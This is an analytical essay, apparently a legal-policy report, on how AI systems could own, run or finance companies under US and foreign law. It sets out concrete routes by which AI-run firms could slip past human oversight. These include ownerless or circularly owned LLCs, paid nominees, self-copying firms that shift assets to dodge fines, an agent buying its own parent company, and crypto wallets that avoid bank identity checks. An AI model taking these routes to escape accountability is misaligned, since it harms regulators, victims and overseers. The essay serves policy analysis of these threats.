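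An A-corp avoids the problem because the law would require it to have identifiable human owners. Delaware could adopt the same rule by adding one clause that requires each applicant to name the humans at the end of its ownership chain and to report any change. With that clause, a firm could not qualify through a chain of owners that includes no human.

### The sponsors' case

In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) support the bill because they believe that a ban would fail and that a recognized legal form would make AI agents visible, traceable and accountable. They also believe this form would give victims a defined entity to sue, with money to pay claims. John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company that leads the partnership developing the AIC, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state. In 2023, Nay argued that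 nothing in several states' laws clearly stops an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge.

They also argue that if no American state gives AI-run companies a carefully regulated place to register, the activity will move offshore and onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a category of non-human corporation in June 2026, so American states do face foreign competition. But a company willing to register in a lax country to avoid a ban might do the same to avoid Delaware's capital rules and inspections. The AIC would mostly attract businesses that want official approval, and the others would stay outside it.

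The sponsors also have their own interests. Delaware earns a large part of its revenue from company registrations, and Norm Ai would help shape the rules for a new market. Their argument may still be right, and a small supervised trial is a sensible way to test it. But these interests are a reason to publish the results and to have someone other than the secretary of state decide whether the trial succeeded.

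### Companies that copy themselves

*The Rights Monster* (2026) objects that a legal form for AI-run firms could help AI systems escape accountability. It is by Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technology. They call companies run entirely by AI "machine corporations", or M-corps, and consider them the start of a slippery slope toward AI systems with so many rights that people lose power.

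Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, recounts their main scenario, in which thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, which allows companies to take the form of DAOs, and do business in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one of them, the group files court challenges, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies and forms new companies to hold them. This resembles a Sybil attack in computer security, in which one attacker pretends to be many users, except that each false identity would be a real company with the right to sue.

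LoPucki warned in 2018 that AI-run companies could copy themselves to survive a ban. Hoel and Aguirre add that copying also weakens fines, which are nearly the only punishment left when there is nobody to imprison. If a company can lose no more than its assets *W*, its expected cost from an accident is *p* × min(*D*, *W*), where *p* is the chance of the accident and *D* is the damage.

Suppose skipping a safety test would save the battery company $3 million but create a 20% chance of the $50 million fire. The expected damage is $10 million, so the test is worth its price. With $20 million in assets, the company's own expected cost is $4 million, so it runs the test. If its AI system first moves production to a sister company with only $5 million, the expected cost falls to $1 million, and skipping the test becomes profitable. People use subsidiaries in the same way, but a human manager who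 hides a known fire risk may also go to prison.

Copying AI systems causes particular trouble for the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues argue that each A-corp would have consistent goals, but their reasons don't imply that different A-corps would have different goals. If copies of one AI system ran a hundred equally rich A-corps, all of them might pursue the same goal. A fine that ruined one A-corp would then take away 1% of the resources devoted to that goal. To deter the A-corps, a court would have to recognize them as a group, which is the counting problem that A-corps were supposed to solve.

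The objection is weaker against Delaware's AIC. An AI agent could copy its software in seconds, but each new AIC would need an application, fresh capital and the committee's approval. The AI agent couldn't flood the courts with claims either, because only the owner can sue in the company's name. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe AICs as suing at the AI agent's direction, which doesn't match the June draft. The capital rules count possible future debts, so a sister company with $5 million and a known fire risk might not qualify. Prosecutions would also be easier than Hoel and Aguirre fear, because Delaware would presume the intent to lie. Hoel and Aguirre expect the evidence of an M-corp's intent to be in AI reasoning logs that could run to millions or billions of documents.

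Hoel and Aguirre make a stronger case when they warn about what might follow the trial. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, a post on his own site, Hoel (2026) argues, as LoPucki did, that an AI system running a company effectively gains the company's rights, including the right to spend money on elections. The draft limits an AIC to activities that serve its stated purpose, so a battery maker would have to explain how a campaign donation related to batteries, but companies are good at justifying such spending. If the trial went well and the state dropped the limits, the AI system would have access to those rights even though no legislature had decided to grant them.

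Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre would prevent this by requiring that an identifiable person actually control each company and answer for its conduct. They would also register AI agents under numbers like license plates, each tied to a human supervisor, and ban AI reasoning that people cannot read. International rules against money laundering could cut M-corps off from banks. These measures are compatible with giving an AI-run firm legal standing. Some would make the A-corp work better, since a common register could reveal that the same AI system was running a hundred companies.

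Their central rule is about control, while the A-corp's is about ownership, and a firm could satisfy one without the other. For example, a human director might have full authority over a company whose profits nobody could claim, or a human owner might receive the profits of a company she didn't know how to direct. Hoel and Aguirre admit they haven't worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as the accountable human. An AI system that controlled both a Delaware AIC and the LLC that owned it could pay the company's human representative to do this.

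## What company law lets AI systems own and run

Existing law stops AI systems from owning anything in their own names, but it does much less to stop them from running companies that own things. No AI system is a legal person, so none can hold shares, own a factory or sue a supplier. A company can do all three, and only some kinds of company need a human to make their decisions.

A legislature could change the rule on personhood. Simon Chesterman, a law professor, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (2020) that most legal systems could create a new category of legal persons for AI, but that the usual arguments don't show they should. Those arguments compare AI systems to companies, or assume that a system nobody can tell apart from a human deserves similar legal status.

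Legal theory wouldn't rule out AI personhood either. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes two leading theories, neither of which requires a legal person to be human or conscious. On the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything that has legal rights or duties, so almost anything could become one, and ships and cities already have. The bundle theory breaks personhood into separate rights and duties, as Leibo and colleagues do.

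### An LLC with no members

In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Bayern proposed a way for software to get most of the practical benefits of personhood without any new law. A later essay by Bayern divides the method into four steps. Suppose an engineer wants to make the battery company's AI system independent. She forms an LLC and becomes its only member. She has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever the AI system decides. She transfers the software and its computers to the LLC, and then she resigns as a member.

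The LLC now owns the AI system that directs it. The system must be able to hire a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default.

The method depends on courts treating the software's output as the company's own decision. Bayern thinks they would, because courts already enforce agreements that pay a business's owners by formulas that software calculates and no human follows in detail. Another law professor, Lauren Scholz, argues that contracts that defer to algorithms may be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern replies that courts routinely enforce much vaguer contracts.

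The engineer's resignation is the step most open to challenge, and its effect depends on the state. More than 20 states base their LLC laws on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act. Under this act, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member, but Bayern reads the rule as a default that the operating agreement can change or remove. New York allows 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement provides. Delaware has a similar rule with a default of 90 days. Virginia sets no default time limit and lets people form an LLC that has no members yet.

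In Delaware, the 90 days are meant to allow time to admit a replacement member, so a court there might well refuse to enforce an agreement that extended the period to a thousand years. Virginia's statute looks more promising for an ownerless firm. Only one state would need to allow such a firm, since other states would normally recognize it.

### Scherer's objections

Bayern's essay answers objections that Scherer raised in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) and in several earlier blog posts. Scherer relies partly on New York's definition of an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", arguing that a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. Bayern replies that the definition doesn't apply where the context requires otherwise, and that the same statute provides for periods without members.

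Scherer also argues that the uniform act requires either members or managers to run an LLC. But the act defines a member-managed LLC as any LLC that isn't manager-managed, so Bayern reads the requirement as excluding nothing. At one point Scherer cited New York's use of "his or her" for managers as a sign that they must be human. Companies have managed other companies in New York for decades, so the wording can't mean that.

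Bayern seems to have a stronger argument than his critics about the wording of the law, but his evidence about its purpose is weaker. Legislators allowed memberless LLCs mainly so that lawyers could form "shelf" companies before clients needed them. A shelf company does nothing while it waits for a client, whereas the battery company would sell batteries, borrow money and sometimes cause harm, such as a warehouse fire. A judge who considered the legislators' purpose could accept shelf companies and still reject a permanent business with no members. No court appears to have ruled on an ownerless LLC run by software.

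### Ways around the member requirement

Even if a state required every LLC to have a member, an LLC could exist without a human owner. Bayern suggests that an engineer form two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then resign from both. Each would then be the other's only member. Delaware's corporation law denies votes to shares held in a similar circle, to stop directors from entrenching themselves. LLC statutes usually have no such rule, and Scherer seems to accept that the arrangement could work in practice.

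Bayern's other method keeps human members but makes them powerless. A founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum each to join an LLC, under an agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any change. The founder then pays 20 of them to promise to vote against everything. At most 980 can vote in favor, so nobody can overrule the AI system. The firm would still have owners, but they would have less control than the woman who inherited the battery company.

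A single member with ordinary powers could rewrite the agreement and take the money. Bayern concedes in his longer essay that this makes a one-member arrangement fragile, although he elsewhere treats such a member's authority as a formality. The law can therefore keep a human in a position to intervene, but only if it both requires a human member and protects her powers.

Enforcement would be difficult even in a state that banned all these methods. Operating agreements are private, and an organizer could name a false member. Neighbors who dislike a company run by software have no obvious grounds to sue it. If a court did order the company to dissolve, the company would continue to exist, and could still sue and defend lawsuits, while somebody paid its debts and sold its property, which can take years. LoPucki accepts Bayern's account of the law and expects AI-run firms to move to whichever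 jurisdiction treats them best.

### Forming a company and running one

Daniel Gervais and John Nay argued in the journal *Science* in October 2023 that the legal system "may be more ready for AI agents than many believe". According to Vanderbilt Law School's summary, *With AI-Managed Corporations on the Horizon*, their essay proposes training AI agents to follow the law and using language models to monitor them. They preferred AI agents to operate inside legal entities, because those are easier to track. In a newspaper article, they added that some states already allow an LLC with no human owner, for example after all the partners have died.

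Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, was more cautious in 2025. According to Government Technology's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*, she told the state's AI commission that an AI agent might raise money or buy companies but probably couldn't start an LLC, because the state's procedures include "human touches". She and Nay now support the AIC.

The two positions are compatible. Gervais and Nay were mostly describing how an AI system could run an LLC, while Patibanda-Sanchez was asking whether it could create one. Bayern's method also starts with a human, who is free to leave once the company exists. If Patibanda-Sanchez is right, an AI system needs one person's help for a short time. Finding that person is a real obstacle for a system acting secretly, but a very small one for a system whose developer wants to set it free.

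### Contracts without a human

For about 25 years, American law has allowed software to make contracts. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act also protects such contracts if the program's action is legally attributable to the person being bound. The software must therefore act for a legal person, which can be a company.

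Suppose the battery company's board tells its AI chief executive to spend no more than $2 million on lithium, and the system signs a contract for $3 million. If the seller didn't know about the limit, the company would almost certainly have to pay, whether courts applied the rules on apparent authority or treated the system as the company's tool.

The case is harder if the seller's AI system had found the board's instruction in a leaked document. A seller who knows about a limit can't reasonably believe that the buyer has authority to exceed it, but courts haven't settled when information held by a program counts as its user's knowledge. The question would rarely come up in an ownerless LLC, because nobody would be there to set limits beyond those the founder wrote into the operating agreement.

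The Air Canada chatbot case is limited evidence about contracts. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning it had carelessly given false information to someone who reasonably relied on it. The tribunal awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. It didn't decide whether a chatbot can agree to new terms on an airline's behalf, and its rulings don't bind other courts.

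A company run by software can be a legal agent, even though the software itself can't. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that neither a principal nor an agent has to be human, because the law's definition of a person includes companies. So if the woman who inherited the battery company signed away her management powers, the company that received them could be an ownerless LLC that no human controls.

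### Countries that require a human director

The LLC is unusually flexible, and many other company forms require a human decision-maker. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, a 2017 paper by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, compared the United States with Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It found that an AI system would have more trouble taking over a company in any of the European countries than in the United States.

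The European Union leaves most rules about directors to its member states. In Germany, only a human can be the managing director of a GmbH, the German form of limited company. German lawyers have debated since 1915 whether a GmbH can exist without members, which could happen if it bought back all its own shares or inherited them from its only owner. Most think it can, but only for a transitional period before it dissolves. One of their main reasons is that a company without members has nobody to make its decisions. Bayern and colleagues observe that an AI system could make those decisions, which would weaken that argument, though the GmbH would still need a human managing director.

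In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study giving the most sophisticated robots the legal status of "electronic persons", which would make them responsible for paying for damage they caused. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, objected that manufacturers would become careless if liability moved to their machines. By 2020 the Parliament instead wanted the law to make clear that AI systems have no legal personality.

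Switzerland relies more on the personal liability of directors. A Swiss company needs at least one human director or managing officer, who may let software run the business. But if the directors hand over every decision, a court might hold them liable for the system's choices as if they were their own. A shareholder could promise to cover the cost, which would make the job safe enough for someone who wanted to collect a fee and do no work. The company itself can promise this only to a limited extent. Directors therefore have the most reason to be careful when the firm has no rich human owner to cover them.

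A business run by a Swiss foundation can be ownerless and still under human control. The foundation has no members and may own and operate a company, but it needs a board of at least three humans, a purpose that the authorities accept, and a government supervisor for as long as it exists. An AI system could do most of a foundation's work. A foundation that existed only to keep an AI system running might be unlawful, because it would benefit nobody else.

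In the United Kingdom, every company needs at least one human director, but a limited liability partnership has no board and needs only two members, both of which can be companies. Those members could agree to treat an AI system's decisions as the partnership's own. British member companies would each still have a human director in charge, but American LLCs might not, and any requirement for one would then have to come from American law.

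### DAO statutes and hidden owners

Several US states have written laws for organizations that run partly on software. Vermont lets an LLC use blockchain technology for all or part of its governance. Wyoming registers decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) as a kind of LLC, and Tennessee lets LLCs convert into decentralized organizations. Utah and New Hampshire recognize DAOs as separate legal entities with limited liability.

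None of these laws makes software a legal person. They matter because many DAOs give votes to whoever holds their digital tokens, and a blockchain checks only whether a voter has the right password. An AI system with the password can therefore vote. If AI systems held most of the tokens, they could control the organization in practice, and its human members might not find out.

Tennessee's law may also let one decentralized organization create another, because a "person" can form one and the state counts companies as persons. An AI-run organization could therefore hire a human lawyer to file the papers for a second one, as long as it found a member to sign them.

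Disclosure rules could reveal that a company has no human owner, but the United States has mostly abandoned its own. The bill that was pending when LoPucki wrote became law in 2021 as the Corporate Transparency Act. It required most small companies to give the federal government the names of the people who owned or controlled them. In March 2025 the Treasury Department exempted all companies formed in the United States, so the battery company would no longer have to report under this law. The United Kingdom, which keeps a public register of the people who control companies, has become stricter and since November 2025 has required new directors to verify their identities.

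Even under the British system, an ownerless firm that reported truthfully would have no owner to name, and someone would have to notice the blank entry and act on it. Disclosure therefore works best alongside a rule that every company must have a human owner or director.

### Laws against AI personhood

AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts 12 states where legislators have introduced bills against AI personhood since 2022, and four where such bills have become law. The first law, Idaho's, had little to do with AI. Its sponsor warned legislators about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. A Washington State legislator proposed a similar bill after voters in one city gave a river legal rights.

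Companies feature more in the recent bills. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) lists the appointment of AI-powered robots as chief executives among the reasons for the state's law. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill wanted to stop companies from blaming AI systems for accidents, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

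| State | Main rule | Status | Effect on an AI-run LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | AI may not receive personhood | Law since 2022 | Probably none |
| North Dakota | Defines "person" for reading state laws, without banning grants of personhood | Law since 2023 | Probably none |
| Utah | No government body may grant or recognize AI personhood | Law since 2024; a court challenge was pending in June 2026 | Probably none |
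| Tennessee | "Person" excludes AI, software, hardware and machines | Law since April 2026 | The AI system can't be a member, but a company it runs apparently can |
| Oklahoma | AI may not receive personhood | Passed the House 94–2 in March 2026, then apparently stalled | Probably none |
| Ohio | AI may not be a person, own property or hold company office | In committee after three hearings | Would void the AI system's appointment as manager |

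Idaho's law, reprinted in *Idaho Legislation*, does not change the personhood of recognized companies and other business entities. Linda Halsey, whose article Liebman cites, argues that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because it conflicts with the personhood of corporations that operate through AI. The conflict exists, but such a company would probably keep its personhood. An LLC is not an AI system, even if one makes all its decisions, and the statute doesn't deny personhood to companies based on who runs them.

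Tennessee's new law has the same gap. It excludes AI and software from the state's definition of a person, according to FastDemocracy's record of the bill, *HB 849* (2025). It doesn't mention companies run by AI, so it may still allow one decentralized organization to form another. AI Frontiers concludes that the four laws change little at present, because AI systems had no rights to lose. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognizing such rights later, and they don't address whether something that isn't a person can run a corporation.

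The laws may also prevent some remedies. A state that forbids its courts to recognize an AI system as a legal person can't adopt Leibo and colleagues' suggestion of letting victims sue the system directly. It could still allow Arbel and colleagues' A-corp, because the legal person would be the company. The Regulatory Review objects that none of the laws or bills it examined has an expiry date or requires anyone to review the evidence. These omissions matter less because companies can easily get around such a ban.

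Oklahoma's bill seems to have gone no further than the House vote. LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) lists no action after April 21. The sponsor told reporters that he might bring back new versions of some of his AI proposals, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).

### What Ohio's bill would do

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* goes much further than the laws already in force. It would void the appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager of any legal entity, or to any similar role. It would also bar AI systems from owning or controlling property, including bank accounts and digital assets. Owners would have to supervise any system that could foreseeably affect people's welfare, property or safety, and failing to do so could count as negligence. The bill has had three hearings, at which the technology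 industry group TechNet opposed it, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation* committee page.

The bill would affect the battery company's four arrangements differently. Software that drafts contracts for human managers could continue as before. The AI chief executive would lose its title, but the company could give it to a human who approved whatever the system recommended. The passive owner would have a new reason to pay attention, because she might be negligent if she didn't.

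The ownerless LLC might still be possible under the bill. Any assets that an AI system generates would belong to the "person" responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, and a company counts as a person. The bill also allows a company to own an AI system. If the ownerless LLC operates the system, the LLC would own those assets and be responsible for supervising the system. A court could object that the operating agreement gives the AI system a role similar to a manager's. But the bill doesn't require a human owner, so it would mainly burden firms that already have one.

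The bill would also leave the shareholders of AI companies well protected. To hold the battery company's parent liable, a victim of the warehouse fire would have to show, for example, that somebody had deliberately given the company too little money in order to avoid paying damages. An owner who had never considered whether the company could pay damages would probably not be personally liable.

### Software that outlives its owner

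An AI system can also operate without a company. Leibo and colleagues describe an "orphan AI" that might earn enough to pay for its own servers and keep running, perhaps causing harm, for years after its owner dies.

They compare this system to a ship. Shipowners often live abroad or hide behind shell companies, so maritime law lets a court arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the victims. A court could similarly seize an AI system's money and "arrest" its core software. For this to work, the system would need a stable identity, such as an entry in an official register or a cryptographic address. The comparison is useful for money and computers, which a court can seize to pay victims, but less so for software, which may have copies elsewhere.

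*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* proposes giving the system a new owner instead. If people can trace it to its maker, the maker should own it. If they can't, and only one person or company uses the server it runs on, that person or company should own it. If it runs on rented cloud servers, it should go to the first party that gains access to the decrypted software and takes custody of it. If nobody thinks this is worth the trouble, a government or charity could pay a bounty.

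The main reason for this proposal is tax. An AI system that prepares tax returns but has no identifiable owner might pay no tax on its earnings, and could then charge less than its competitors. Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns the agents that AI agents create without instructions, which would make the problem grow by itself. A rule that rewards whoever gains access first could encourage people to break into systems whose owners were only temporarily hard to find. But it would also let people reach wealth held by ownerless software, which partly answers those who consider ownership by AI systems the dangerous step.

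The ownerless LLC would defeat this remedy. Software that belongs to an LLC isn't abandoned, so nobody can claim it by taking it, and the LLC could sue anyone who tried. Bayern's method would thus give an AI system the protection of property law against people who want to capture it, which a digital wallet or a rented server can't provide.

The table shows US law as of late 2026. "Doubtful" means that the statutes can be read to allow the activity, but courts haven't settled whether it is lawful.

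| Activity | AI system in its own name | AI system running a human-owned company | AI system running an ownerless LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning property and shares | Barred | Allowed; the company is the owner | Doubtful; the company is the owner if it can lawfully continue without human members |
| Managing a firm | Barred as a director or as an LLC's formal manager | Allowed day to day; a Delaware corporation also needs a human director | Doubtful |
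| Making contracts | Barred as a party | Allowed in the company's name | Doubtful, though courts may hesitate to undo completed deals |
| Suing and being sued | Barred | Allowed in the company's name | Allowed while the company exists, including while it closes after a dissolution |

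## Bank accounts, digital money and trading partners

The ownerless battery company might be lawful and still fail because it couldn't pay for lithium. Its suppliers want dollars, most dollars move between bank accounts, and banks must identify their customers. An AI system can avoid banks by using digital money, which it can hold without proving its identity, but then it has to find sellers who accept that money.

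### Opening a bank account

One of the two checks US banks make establishes who the customer is. Under the federal rule, reprinted in eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, a human customer gives a name, a date of birth, an address and an identification number. An AI system has no date of birth or taxpayer number, so it can't be the customer. A company gives its name, place of business and taxpayer number, and the bank can confirm that it exists from documents such as certified articles of incorporation. The bank has to look into the people who control the account only if it can't verify the company in other ways. An ownerless LLC might therefore pass this check without the bank looking into any person.

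The other check is meant to identify the people behind the company. The regulation, as published in the eCFR, defines two kinds of "beneficial owner". One is any individual who directly or indirectly owns at least 25% of the company. There may be no such person, since five equal owners hold 20% each and the 1,000 paid strangers in Bayern's arrangement hold far less. The other is a single individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct the company, such as an executive officer. Every company subject to the rule has to name one, even if it has no owners. Banking rules therefore require a human who is in charge, or at least agrees to be listed as such, while some LLC statutes may not.

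Banks don't have to investigate a company's owners very deeply. According to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, a bank can take the owners' details from a form certified by the individual who opens the account. Banks used to have to repeat the check whenever a company opened another account, but FinCEN ended that requirement in February 2026. According to Orrick's *FinCEN grants 'exceptive relief' from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026), banks now have to check only when a company opens its first account, when facts cast reasonable doubt on the earlier information, and when the bank's own risk procedures require it.

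The change spares ordinary businesses some paperwork, but it makes it easier to miss when a company later stops being owned by humans. Suppose an AI agent running a Delaware AIC used the profits to buy the LLC that owned it. The company would still have the account it opened two years earlier, with the engineer's name on file, and the bank might have no reason to ask again who owns it.

Some transactions also require a human to be present. Under eCFR's *Identification required*, a bank must record the name and address of the individual who presents a reportable transaction, such as a large cash deposit. This requirement does not hinder a company that pays electronically.

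### Tax numbers, leases, insurance and payroll

A US bank will not open a company's account until the company has a taxpayer number or has applied for one. The Internal Revenue Service requires most applicants for a number to name a "responsible party", who must be an individual. One cooperative human is therefore enough for this step too, and the battery company's founder could apply before resigning.

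Landlords and insurers mostly set their own conditions, so either can turn a company away or decide that the money is good enough. A landlord who rents a factory to a new company may want a person to guarantee the rent. If the company has no owner to do this, a large deposit might satisfy the landlord instead. An insurer will want to know who is responsible for fire safety, and if the answer is false, it may refuse to pay when the warehouse burns down.

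A firm needs a human for payroll only while it has employees. American employers must examine each new worker's identity documents, and someone must sign a federal form confirming this. The companies in the Production Web have retired their workers, so they have no payroll.

### Money that needs only a key

A blockchain is a shared ledger kept by many computers. Someone who holds money on it has an account and a private key, a long secret number used to sign payments. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a single private key controls each ordinary account on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. The computers that keep the ledger check that the signature is valid, but not whether a human, a company or a program produced it.

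Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, consider such wallets necessary for an AI system that pays for its own operation, because it has no legal identity to show a bank. In practice, then, an AI system can hold and spend money without a person, even if no court recognizes its ownership.

But the key has to be stored somewhere, and whoever runs the computer can usually copy it. Secure hardware offers some protection. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) describes a design that keeps an agent's keys and decision-making code safe even from its host. The host could still switch the machine off, and if no other copy of the key existed, nobody could then spend the money.

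Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish automation from independence in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. A wallet lets software pay without waiting for human approval, as conventional payment systems also can, but it doesn't protect the software from the people who run its servers.

To become financially independent, an AI system would have to break even. Qu and colleagues define this as expected revenue that at least covers the cost of running the model, renting servers, using outside tools, paying transaction fees and repeating failed work. They mention one agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model whose developer reports running costs of about $1 an hour. An agent with those earnings and that model would spend $168 a week on the model and have $32 left for everything else. These figures come from two different systems, but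 they suggest that an AI system would need little money to keep running, though far more to buy a battery factory.

A developer might also want a share of the earnings. Qu and colleagues describe three ways to arrange the wallets of an agent that copies itself. Each copy could keep all its earnings, all the copies could share a wallet with the developer, or each could keep what it needs and send part of the surplus to the developer. They expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear early, because those give someone a reason to build the system. In both, a human takes out money much as a shareholder would, and wealth that no human can reach accumulates only if the copies keep everything.

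### Where people come back in

Some cloud services and sellers of AI computing already accept cryptocurrency, so an AI system could pay for its own operation without using a bank. Identity checks can still be an obstacle. Allen and colleagues cite tests in which AI models managed many of the steps needed to copy themselves onto rented computers but had particular trouble with identity verification. Greater capability will make the technical steps easier without giving a model a legal identity.

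Buying physical goods involves more people. The battery company needs lithium, land and machines from sellers who mostly have to pay their own bills in dollars. It could offer them digital money, but somebody would have to exchange it for dollars. Since 2013, FinCEN has treated businesses that exchange virtual currency as money transmitters, with duties that ordinary users don't have. As a result, Allen and colleagues explain, regulation applies mainly where digital money is converted to or from ordinary currency. Two AI systems that pay each other from their own wallets never have to convert it.

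Most agents pay each other in stablecoins rather than bitcoin, because bitcoin's price moves too much. Stablecoins are digital tokens whose issuers try to keep each one worth a dollar. Circle and Tether, which issue two of the main stablecoins, can freeze tokens and have done so at the request of sanctions authorities. A frozen token stays in the wallet, but whoever holds the wallet's key can no longer move it.

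In one version of the Production Web, companies abandon banks for digital currencies that leave auditors no paper trail. If they used today's main stablecoins, they would still depend on banks, which hold the reserves behind the tokens, and on a handful of regulated issuers. Public blockchains also keep a permanent record of payments, listed by account number instead of name. A government that knew which accounts belonged to the companies could have much of their money frozen.

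The companies could switch to a currency without an issuer. They would then face price swings, and outsiders might charge them more or refuse to sell to them. These problems would matter less as the companies bought more from one another. Freezing their money is therefore most useful early in the story, while they still need human suppliers, but governments also have the least reason to do it then.

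### Payment systems built for AI agents

Since 2025, businesses have built several ways for AI agents to pay for things. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced schemes that let an agent use a digital stand-in for a customer's card. Google followed in September with the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in which a user signs a digital "mandate" stating what an agent may buy, giving the seller evidence that a person authorized the purchase. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced x402, which lets a website answer a request with a price and software pay it immediately, usually in stablecoins.

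The table treats the agent as its user's instrument, as DeMott does. The last column is an inference from that rule and from how each kind of payment works.

| System | Whose money moves | Where a human appears | Who probably bears the loss if the agent buys the wrong thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa's and Mastercard's agent payments | The cardholder's | The card account belongs to a person or company that the bank has identified | The cardholder, unless the seller refunds her or the card's dispute rules help |
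| AP2 | The user's | The user signs the mandate | The user, if the purchase fits the mandate; otherwise it depends on the payment method |
| x402 | That of whoever controls the wallet | Possibly nowhere | The payer, because the transfer is final |

Card payments and AP2 are designed for agents acting for a person or company, so they are useful to an AI-run firm with a human owner but of little use to an AI system on its own. x402 would work for both. It is designed for small payments, which never became popular on the web, partly because people didn't want to decide whether each article was worth a few cents. An agent can make that decision quickly within limits its user has set.

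The party receiving the money may care less about who owns the agent than about whether it will deliver. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents advertise their skills on "Agent Cards", but each card contains only what the agent's side claims. A blockchain registry can preserve such claims and add reviews, but recording them does not make them true. Allen and colleagues point out that an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done damage, and that its anonymous operator can then start again under another name.

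One proposal is to build limits into the payment system, such as spending caps and automatic halts when an agent spends unusually fast. These could protect the battery company from its own AI chief executive. But somebody has to set them, and an ownerless firm might have nobody with a reason to do so. Common standards are also at an early stage. Xia and colleagues counted 13 proposed Ethereum standards that deal directly with AI agents, two of which were final.

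Reid and colleagues expect agents to trade more and more with unknown partners on the open internet. Large suppliers will probably still insist on knowing whom they can sue before they sign a long-term contract, such as one to supply lithium for ten years.

### Truth Terminal

The best-known AI system said to be rich is Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by the researcher Andy Ayrey. He gave it an account on X in July 2024, and it attracted followers with crude jokes, a made-up religion and appeals for money. Within a week, according to Pirate Wires, it was negotiating with the investor Marc Andreessen, who offered $50,000 in bitcoin. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that Ayrey confirmed the payment.

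Traders then created a digital token based on one of the chatbot's jokes and donated some to its wallet, hoping that the publicity would raise the price. The total market value of all the tokens reached $1.3 billion, but Truth Terminal's wallet held only a small part of them. The Daily Dot valued the wallet at nearly half a million dollars, while Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, put the chatbot's tokens at over a million.

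Ayrey controlled the wallet. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* quotes a post in which he wrote that he managed it and would transfer it to a trust or something similar. The article adds that the chatbot couldn't trade because it could produce only text and memes. Ayrey also helped decide what it wrote, telling Agnew that he chose among different branches of its output. When Ayrey talked with the chatbot, it repeatedly offered to give him all its money.

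In January 2025 Ayrey set up a foundation that, according to Pirate Wires, lets Truth Terminal enter contracts with the help of human custodians. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* reports that the foundation manages the wallet's assets and the chatbot's intellectual property as a short-term step toward making the AI system autonomous. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* reports that Ayrey himself privately sold the project's holdings of another token, Fartcoin.

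The "AI millionaire" was a chatbot whose creator kept money for it. It did not legally own the money and, as far as these accounts show, did not control it in practice either. The case should still worry anyone who relies on AI systems being unable to find human helpers. Ayrey told Agnew that the model had used humor to persuade him to act on its behalf, and strangers sent it money because they expected to profit. If a chatbot that posted crude jokes could attract an investor, a custodian and a foundation, a more capable system could probably find someone to sign documents for it.

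### Nominees and shell companies

Criminals have used nominees and shell companies for decades, so there is some evidence about how well identity checks deal with them. *The Puppet Masters*, a 2011 study by Emile van der Does de Willebois and colleagues for the World Bank and the United Nations, examined 213 large corruption cases and found that 150 involved at least one company, trust or similar vehicle that helped hide the owner. The study looked only at corruption cases, so it doesn't show what share of all shell companies hide their owners.

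For *Global Shell Games*, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and wrote to more than 3,700 businesses around the world that set up shell companies. In nearly half of the replies, the provider didn't ask for proper identification. Many countries have tightened their rules since then, but the United States has exempted its own companies from reporting their owners to the federal government.

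The banking rule covers indirect ownership through any arrangement or understanding, so a bank that discovers a nominee should keep looking for the individual behind her. If she takes her instructions from an AI system, there may be no individual to find. Investigators can often catch a corrupt official by finding out who lives in the house that a shell company bought, but an AI system that spends its money on computers leaves fewer clues of this kind.

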